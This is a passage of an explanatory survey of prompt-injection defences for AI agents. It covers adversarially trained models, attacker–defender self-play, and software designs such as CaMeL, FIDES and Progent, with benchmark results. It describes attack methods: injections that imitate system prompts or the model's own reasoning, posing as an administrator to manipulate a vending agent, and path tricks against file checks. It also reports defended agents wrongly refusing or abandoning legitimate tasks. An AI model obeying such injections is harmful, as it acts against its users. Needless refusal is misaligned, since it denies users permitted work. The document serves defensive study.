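AgentDojo's fixed attack had a 2% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of scenarios with their adaptive search. They also attacked StruQ using its own test, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. Their trained attacker succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating a system prompt inside the data, even though the developers had trained the model to follow no instructions there.

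Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, trains a model on harmful answers, changing its weights until its internal activations on such text no longer resemble the original model's. This disrupts a harmful answer as the model writes it. The model is also trained to keep its usual activations on harmless text. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker achieved a 100% success rate against the defence on HarmBench, although the method might have been expected to stop unseen jailbreaks because it targets harmful output rather than the wording of requests.

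Nasr and colleagues conclude from image classifiers that developers of language models should not expect training on a fixed set of attacks to be enough. Training a classifier on a stored set of altered images did not protect it from new ones. The only adversarial training that gave meaningful robustness searched for new attacks against the current weights at every stage, and it protected only against the kind of attack it searched for.

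### SecPO and the choice of reference model

Chen and colleagues found another problem in Meta-SecAlign, in the loss itself. Under certain conditions, minimizing the DPO loss is equivalent to maximizing this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(π_θ on injected input ‖ π_undef on injected input)

Training gives a higher reward to responses that ignore the injected instruction. It also penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This penalty is useful in ordinary preference training because the original model writes well and the developer wants to preserve that. But when the input contains an injection, the original model often obeys it, so the penalty pushes the model in training back towards the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

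A better anchor would be an ideal model, or oracle, that meets two requirements. An injection must not change its responses, and on clean input it must respond as the original model does:

π_oracle(y | x_inj) = π_oracle(y | x_clean)

π_oracle(y | x_clean) = π_undef(y | x_clean)

Here x_clean is the same input without the injection, and y is any response. Together the two equations give:

π_oracle(y | x_inj) = π_undef(y | x_clean)

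Nobody has such an oracle, but the right-hand side needs only the original model and the clean input. The developer has both, having made each injected input by adding something to a clean one. SecPO, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore keeps the DPO loss and changes what the frozen model reads:

margin = β × log[π_θ(y_w | x_inj) ÷ π_undef(y_w | x_clean)] − β × log[π_θ(y_l | x_inj) ÷ π_undef(y_l | x_clean)]

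A model's preference here is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the answer to the injection. In an invented example, the original model's preference is +50 on the clean input and −50 on the injected one, and β is 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, as its preference on the injected input rises.

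| Preference on the injected input | Push from DPO | Push from SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| −50 (start of training) | 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| 0 (both answers equally likely) | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| +50 (as on clean input) | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

When the model is as likely to obey the injection as to do its job, DPO's gradient is nearly zero because the model is already much better than the original. SecPO's gradient is still almost at full strength. The two gradients would be equally strong if the injection had not affected the original model at all, so SecPO's extra training signal is concentrated on examples where the injection worked. In one pair of training runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the average log-probability of the rejected responses fell to about −400 with DPO and −700 with SecPO.

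Chen and colleagues also used adversarial training in place of Meta-SecAlign's fixed injections. For each training example, they ran PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, against the latest version of the model for 30 rounds of eight candidates, then trained on the best of the 240. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama 3.1 8B. They reused the resulting injections to train the larger Qwen3.6 27B, which took 7 hours on eight processors.

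The table compares three versions of Qwen3.6 27B. All the AgentDojo figures include sandwiching.

| Measure | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign's method | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack: ASR | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive search: ASR@800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, a set of strong fixed attacks: ASR | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
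| AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| Average of six other tests of ability | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |

The 8.8% is seven of the 80 scenarios in the adaptive search. Meta-SecAlign's method left 63 open to attack, only two fewer than with no training. The 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured was for an earlier model trained with the same method. SecPO shows no clear loss of utility. Meta-SecAlign appears to lead on AgentDyn, but only by three of the 60 ordinary tasks.

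Both the new loss and the stronger training attacks contributed to the 8.8%. Chen and colleagues separated their effects on SEP, a test of instruction-following with injected requests. Against the same kind of search, Qwen's ASR@800 was 93.7% with Meta-SecAlign's method, 60.9% after adding the stronger attacks, and 13.3% after adding the new loss as well. For Llama, the figures were 89.1%, 29.2% and 12.3%. The loss accounted for more of the drop on Qwen, while the attacks accounted for more of it on Llama, perhaps because they had been optimized against Llama.

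This is much better evidence than Meta-SecAlign's 2%, because the attack was adaptive, was of a kind not used in training, and succeeded against the undefended model in 65 of the 80 scenarios. But the developers ran the test themselves, with only one attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the target's reasoning switched off. The agent-swarm tests showed how much a stronger attacker can change such a result.

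Many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the agent read in a project's README file that the tests would pass only if it wrote and ran extra code that used MD5, a weak method for computing short fingerprints of data. The agent did so and also made the repair the user had asked for. On DTaP, the agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so the user might not notice anything wrong. The average cost of a successful attack did rise, from $5.92 to $34.90.

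### Training an attacker and its defenders together

A stored attack, however strong, does not change when the defence improves. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trained by self-play, so that attacker and defenders learned from each other. One round goes like this:

1. The software picks a defending model, an ordinary task, a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, and a harmful goal, such as sending an access key to an outside address.
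2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. If it breaks the rules, for example by altering text that a real attacker could not reach, it earns nothing.
4. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task. Training then updates both models.

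The defender gains no reward by abandoning the task. For jailbreaks, a model scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. When the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen models and tried each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. The whole run took about as much computation as reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

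OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's post, also titled *GPT-Red*, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. The human figure is probably the average success rate of individual attacks, since the paper compares average rates. It can't be the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. The Arena's organizers selected at least 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine per scenario, so people must have succeeded in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%.

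If so, the comparison is between single attacks by people and attacks that GPT-Red could first test on the target. That access explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it could not query the target and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. The paper also says that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

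GPT-Red also succeeded against a real product, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel someone else's order.

### How much GPT-5.6 gained

GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in the self-play. Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. (Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already contributed to models from GPT-5.2 on, according to the paper, or from GPT-5.3 on, according to the post.)

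The largest measured gain is against fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the hostile text imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model continues from it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 on the instruction hierarchy but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. According to the post, 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections now succeed, and GPT-5.6 fails one sixth as often on the hardest direct-injection test as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

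Those figures mostly measure resistance to the attacker that supplied the training attacks, so they are a weak test of whether the resistance generalizes. In a harder test, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and held out the stronger half for evaluation. It also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the held-out attacks, depending on the set. Labelling and scoring errors keep any model from a perfect score, but the model may still fail against a large share of the attacks in the set where it did worst.

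When GPT-Red generated new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the Arena's scenarios, with access to the model and with OpenAI's outer safeguards off, under 4% of attempts succeeded. Previously recorded attacks by humans in the Arena all failed. GPT-5.6 still needs to be tested against skilled people, or an automated attacker built by another developer, who can adapt their attacks to what they see.

### More attacks, weaker defence?

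If a model learns only to recognize the attacks in its training data, adding more attacks may help little. In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on a larger set of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The report is based on experiments by He and colleagues.

The researchers ran two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice scenarios and saved every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.8% of the scenarios and produced 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.4% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on each collection, once with reinforcement learning and once on example answers. They tested the trained agents in 40 AgentDojo scenarios with one fixed attack and two adaptive searches that were not used in training.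 The table gives the highest of the three success rates, and its last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attacker.

| Agent and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, example answers | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
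| Llama 3.1 8B, example answers | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Each of the 40 scenarios is worth 2.5 points, so PISmith's larger collection did worse by eight scenarios in the first row, one in the third and two in the last, and better by one in the second. Only the first difference is large enough to take seriously. On Llama, the two collections were also almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections. The table includes no untrained agents, so "easier to hijack" means easier than an agent trained on the other collection. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily give a better defence, but it doesn't show that adding attacks to a collection weakens the defence.

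He and colleagues suspect that PISmith and RL-Hammer kept repeating a few strategies in new words. To measure this, they had a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, omitting details such as names and account numbers. They condensed the descriptions into a short list of basic strategies, then scored how well that list explained attacks from another source, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With Qwen as the target, the score for RL-Hammer's collection of attacks levelled off at about 0.20 while the collection was still growing.

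Their attacker, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for a successful attack that its current list does not explain:

extra reward = attack succeeded (1 or 0) × (1 − share of the attack explained by the list)

Its collection reached a score of about 0.60 and gave the lowest success rates in all four rows of the table. But it was also the largest collection, with 8,299 injections for Qwen, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of size. Separating them would require training agents on collections of the same size but different variety.

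Chen and colleagues tested whether training on stronger attacks helps when the number of attacks stays the same. They took SecOPD, another defence that works by training, and replaced only the injections in its training data with their own optimized ones. This lowered the ASR@800 on SEP under adaptive search from 86.7% to 34.4%.

Their main results also suggest that adversarial training teaches a model more than how to recognize familiar attacks. They trained the model on single text requests with attacks from PAIR, yet it resisted attacks from different search methods in agent tasks. It also resisted instructions written on images, where none of up to 1,600 attempts succeeded, while attacks against Meta-SecAlign's method succeeded 77–100% of the time. Overfitting is a serious objection to training on a fixed template, as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign showed. This objection is weaker for training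 on strong and varied attacks, but the attacks that still succeed suggest a limit. A model can learn to ignore text that looks like an outside command and still accept a false statement about what its task requires.

PIPETTE's full method, which also trains the agent in a new way, has had a less demanding test. Adaptive search succeeded in at most 10% of scenarios against the three models that He and colleagues trained with the full method, including gpt-oss-20b. But the attacker was the small 4-billion-parameter model and made about 250 attempts per scenario, so the result is not comparable with SecPO's 8.8%.

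### Wrongful refusals and unfinished work

A model that can do less is harder to attack, so a low attack success rate may partly reflect lost ability. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before any defensive training, but only 15.5% after He and colleagues trained it on example answers with RL-Hammer's attacks. That loss may partly explain the trained model's fairly low attack success rate in the table above, 15.0%. With reinforcement learning on the same attacks, the model completed 29.9% of the ordinary tasks.

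The usual reward may be part of the cause. In these experiments, an agent earned 1 if it finished the user's task without obeying the injection and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignored the injection but then gave up got the same 0 as one that sent the attacker the files, so the reward didn't distinguish excessive caution from obedience. PIPETTE's training adds a reward for each token:

token reward = log[P(token if told to ignore the injection) ÷ P(token if told to follow it)]

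During training the developer knows where the injection is, so the software can calculate how likely the model is to produce each token under the user's instruction and under the injected one. Tokens that belong to the user's task get a higher reward, even in a failed attempt. After training with this reward and another for checking whether each planned action serves the user's request, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, about as many as before training, and Qwen3-4B went from 61.9% to 64.9%.

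Dhouib and colleagues found that defensive training can make a model avoid legitimate directions in tool results along with hostile ones. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password and to complete the task without further help. The site sends a verification code, which the agent can look up with its tools. The original model looks it up and finishes, but a model with defensive training stops and asks the user for the code. Training had penalized it for following hostile directions in tool results and given it little practice in following legitimate ones, so avoiding both was an easy solution.

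The paper that introduces RAISED, a training method, measures how far training shifts a model's behaviour on questions that involve no tools and no attacks. It compares Gemma 4 12B's next-token probabilities on 500 such questions before and after training. Training on example answers moved the probabilities 44 times as far as RAISED did, measured by KL divergence, and DPO moved them 29 times as far. RAISED trains the model to reproduce its original probabilities for every token, with or without an injection in the input. The training also includes tasks that the model can finish only by acting on what a tool returns.

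On AgentDojo, RAISED lowered Gemma's ordinary performance by one percentage point, while SecAlign++, a defence of the same family as Meta-SecAlign, lowered it by seven. Both reduced the success of fixed attacks from 39.5% to about 1%. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of only two points on AgentDojo with Meta-SecAlign's method on Qwen3.6 27B, so the loss seems to vary a good deal with the model.

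Commercial models are harder to judge because outsiders can't compare them with versions that lack the defensive training. In its post, OpenAI says that GPT-Red's attacks left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected and that tests for wrongful refusals found no problem, but it gives no figures. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5, the model with no successful attacks in Anthropic's browser tests, on AgentDyn's ordinary tasks. It completed 70.0%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the much smaller undefended Qwen3.6 27B. They inspected its failures and found that needless refusals accounted for a substantial part of the gap.

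## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Training makes an agent harder to mislead, but Kurakin and colleagues showed that strong attackers still succeed. In defence by design, developers therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control what the model writes, and they use ordinary software to restrict which actions that output can cause. For example, an email that misleads an agent into trying to send a file to a stranger matters much less if the agent has no way to send it.

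Most such designs combine two old ideas from computer security, least privilege and information-flow labels. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current job needs. For example, an agent that summarizes email needs to read messages but not to send them. Software attaches information-flow labels to each piece of data to record where it came from and who may see it. The software copies these labels to anything it computes from the data, so an address taken from a stranger's email is still labeled as coming from the stranger several steps later.

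### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the best-known design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed using one model that plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this split is not enough because an attacker may still change the data in a correctly chosen tool call, such as the address on an email. CaMeL adds labels and a policy check to prevent this.

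1. The planner, a language model, receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the tool calls for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The planner never sees what the tools return.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a quarantined model without tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable.
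4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy and runs the call only if the policy allows it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the budget file to the address in Julia's latest email. The planner writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, opens the file and sends it. Suppose also that the policy lets the program send a file only to an address the user typed or to someone who can already read the file. For any other address, the software asks the user.

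| What Julia's email contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| The address of an accountant who can already read the file | The software sends the file |
| The address of a new accountant | The software asks the user |
| The first accountant's address, and an instruction to forward the tax documents | The program has no step that forwards tax documents, so they stay where they are |
| An attacker's address, written by someone who broke into Julia's account | The software asks the user |

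The software cannot tell the new accountant from the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case and confirms that the recipient's address keeps its "untrusted" label after the quarantined model extracts it. But the label shows only that the address came from an email, not whether it is the right one. If the user approves the address without checking it, the attacker gets the file. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that approval requests cause fatigue and let attackers target the user's judgement.

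### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee to mean that the agent makes only tool calls that follow a program written from trusted information and satisfy the policy. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, for example whether it replies to an email, but cannot add a new branch.

The guarantee does not require the quarantined model to resist injections. It does rest on other assumptions:

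- The user's request and the tool descriptions contain no hostile text.
- Every piece of data starts with the right label.
- The policy forbids the calls that would do harm.
- The interpreter and the tools work as intended.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) names trust in the initial prompt as one of the design's three main gaps, along with manipulated output and side channels. A side channel reveals information through an agent's behaviour, not through the data it sends. If an agent visits a public web page only when a private file mentions a merger, the page's owner can learn of the merger from the visit. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which used an error the attacker could trigger.

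### How FIDES and Progent differ

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. It labels the conversation as well as the data. When it combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

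readers of the result = readers of A ∩ readers of B

If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both.

Once untrusted text enters the conversation, everything the model does next counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing such text in variables, which the model can pass to tools without reading. Its policies allow an important action only if the call is trusted, and let data reach only permitted readers. A policy can be stricter about the recipient of a message than about its text.

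Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, take a simpler approach that does not track where data came from. Progent compares the name and arguments of each tool call with a list of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For instance, a rule might permit Slack messages only to the user's own account. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then tests whether each change is a narrowing:

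narrowing ⟺ every call the new rules allow was already allowed by the old ones

Progent automatically applies rule changes that narrow the agent's permissions, and any other change needs approval. An injection that misleads the rule-writing model therefore cannot widen those permissions unless someone approves the change or a setting allows it.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Sources and permitted readers of each value | Trust and permitted readers of each value and of the conversation | The tool and arguments of each call, but not their origin |
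| What it enforces | A program written in advance, and a policy on labels | A policy on labels at every step | The current rules, which cannot widen without approval |
| Who writes the rules | People, for each set of tools | People | A language model, with optional fixed rules from people |
| What the developer must change | The whole agent | The planner | Only the connection between agent and tools |

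### Security and utility on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces with policy checks on and off. The table gives results for GPT-4o. The last four columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The attack counts leave out cases that AgentDojo misjudged, such as calls the policy had blocked.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
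|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks alone stopped every attack, but they severely limited the basic agent, because reading one untrusted email barred it from most later actions. FIDES's variables recovered part of the lost utility in every area except travel. FIDES recovered more with a stronger model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, completing 68% of travel tasks with the checks on. FIDES also needs extra calls to the quarantined model, which Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce.

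Narisetty and colleagues cite results from CaMeL's developers, who tested it with the reasoning model o3. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

An independent test found a much larger loss of utility. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL and Progent on three of AgentDojo's workplaces, leaving out the office suite. Their attacker, a language model, revised each injection over six rounds, knowing only how often it had worked. "Tasks" is again the share completed without an attack, and the ASR is the share of test cases in which the final injection succeeded.

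| Model | No defence: tasks | ASR | CaMeL: tasks | ASR | Progent: tasks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 52.4% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 63.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 34.7% | 28.1% | 0.3% | 57.9% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 16.5% | 38.6% | 0.5% | 78.9% | 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 1.8% | 40.4% | 0.5% | 63.2% | 0.5% |

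All the successful attacks on CaMeL were in AgentDojo's travel tasks. They might not have broken CaMeL's guarantee, since Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo also counts attacks as successful when they change only the agent's text.

CaMeL reduced these models' utility by 25 to 51 percentage points, far more than the 7 points its developers measured with o3. Part of the difference probably comes from how well each model can write a correct program without seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as models get better at this, and their tests on multi-agent systems show such a trend. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed the most tasks with no defence and lost the most utility under CaMeL, so general ability does not fully explain the loss.

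Progent did better in its developers' own tests, where it cut the ASR of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved utility. But the software approved every request to widen the rules in those tests, so the approval requirement did not contribute to the result. The initial rules alone reduced the ASR to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and each widening, the ASR fell to zero. Only 6% of proposed changes would have widened the rules, so a real user would have had few requests to review.

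Both designs did badly on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. Under Progent, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs extensive policies for each workplace, but they cite an earlier study in which it completed no tasks with any model. Some loss of this kind is deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs explicitly prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, in exchange for security.

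### Four hard cases

The designs are weakest where an attack needs no unauthorized action. Costa and colleagues describe an email that causes the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent sends the summary to the right person, as the user asked, and violates no rule. A false fact would also get through. A stricter policy could require the text of the message to be trusted, but then the agent could not send a summary of any outside email. The developers of CaMeL and Progent explicitly exclude attacks that affect only text.

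A misled agent can also make a harmful choice among permitted actions. If a user lets the agent choose a hotel, a dishonest review may lead it to book the attacker's hotel, which is a permitted action. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested an outside check that limited each agent to certain files. No agent removed a file outside its limits in 1,350 trials, although 750 ended before any model ran. But an intermediary with valid permission got files within the limits deleted in 31 of 42 trials. *DelegateGuard* (2026) similarly proves that if its rules permit a channel that outsiders can see, some sequence of permitted calls can send any secret out through it.

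Some tasks, such as "do everything on my to-do list", cannot be planned without reading untrusted text. CaMeL's planner can't write the steps for these tasks because the steps depend on text it doesn't see. FIDES can handle narrower versions. If the user asks the agent to add any meeting requested by email to the calendar, the quarantined model reports only whether an email contains a request. If the answer is yes, the main model creates the event with details it never sees. An attacker could add a false meeting this way but couldn't trigger a bank transfer. Progent would ask for approval to widen the rules, so someone would still have to decide whether the to-do list can be trusted.

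Tasks in which the right steps depend on the data are common. Costa and colleagues found that they make up about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. They also seem especially vulnerable. When Ma and colleagues tested a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence, it succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside text determine the action and 43.3% of cases where the user specified everything. The higher figure covers only four user tasks.

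None of the three designs is meant to stop a jailbreak, because they all trust the user's request. If the user asks for a fraudulent email and the model agrees to write it, the software treats the request as legitimate. A company could add fixed rules that bar certain tools or recipients, but these rules cannot detect whether an email they allow is fraudulent. The same trust can also hurt honest users, because if someone tricks a user into pasting in hostile text, the software treats that text as part of the user's request.

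### Fixed tests and faulty rules

Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe Research, whose parent company builds agent-security tools. In June 2026 they warned that all these systems had been validated only on fixed tests, the method that had earlier made a dozen breakable defences look strong. The body of their paper qualifies this claim, noting that Progent's developers had attacked the model that updates the rules and reported success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2%.

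They then tested Progent themselves, using the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule-writer. The standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. An injection that tried to fool the rule-writer by presenting the hostile action as already authorized succeeded in 2.6%. But this injection was a single handwritten template that was not adjusted after failures, and it may have been less persuasive to the agent than the standard attack. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

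The attacker in Ma and colleagues' test does learn from its failures, but only over six rounds and without knowing which defence it faces. Neither test shows what a well-resourced attacker who had studied the rules could do.

An attacker facing software-enforced rules would look for different weaknesses than one facing a detector. No wording can make the software ignore a rule, so the attacker needs a mistake in the policy, the labels or the code, or a way to influence whoever can change the rules. *INFUSE* shows how much depends on the policy. It adapted CaMeL's main principle and Progent's rules to agents that type commands into an operating system, and neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks on any of five models. This is probably because a single command tool can do almost anything, which makes it hard to write rules that are both safe and useful. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion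 to its own adaptations.

Small coding errors in the checks that enforce an agent's limits can also let harmful actions through. In Leong's trials, agents made 83 attempts to delete files outside their limits. In 34 of these, the path looked permitted but led through a link to a file elsewhere. The check stopped these attempts because it followed the links, but it would have allowed them if it had looked only at the text of the path.

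Fixed tests can miss labeling mistakes entirely. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. This gave them a clean baseline, but it meant that no attack could come through a field wrongly marked as trusted. In a real company, someone has to label every data source, and according to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

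Peters-Gill and colleagues found a labelling failure between agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. A database agent retrieved the records, one of which contained an injection, and the coordinator put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the injection and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

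They fixed this with a protocol that passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their benchmark, which extends AgentDojo to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the new protocol. A tester who saw only the 0.2% would have little reason to suspect that one injected instruction could take over the messaging agent's plan.
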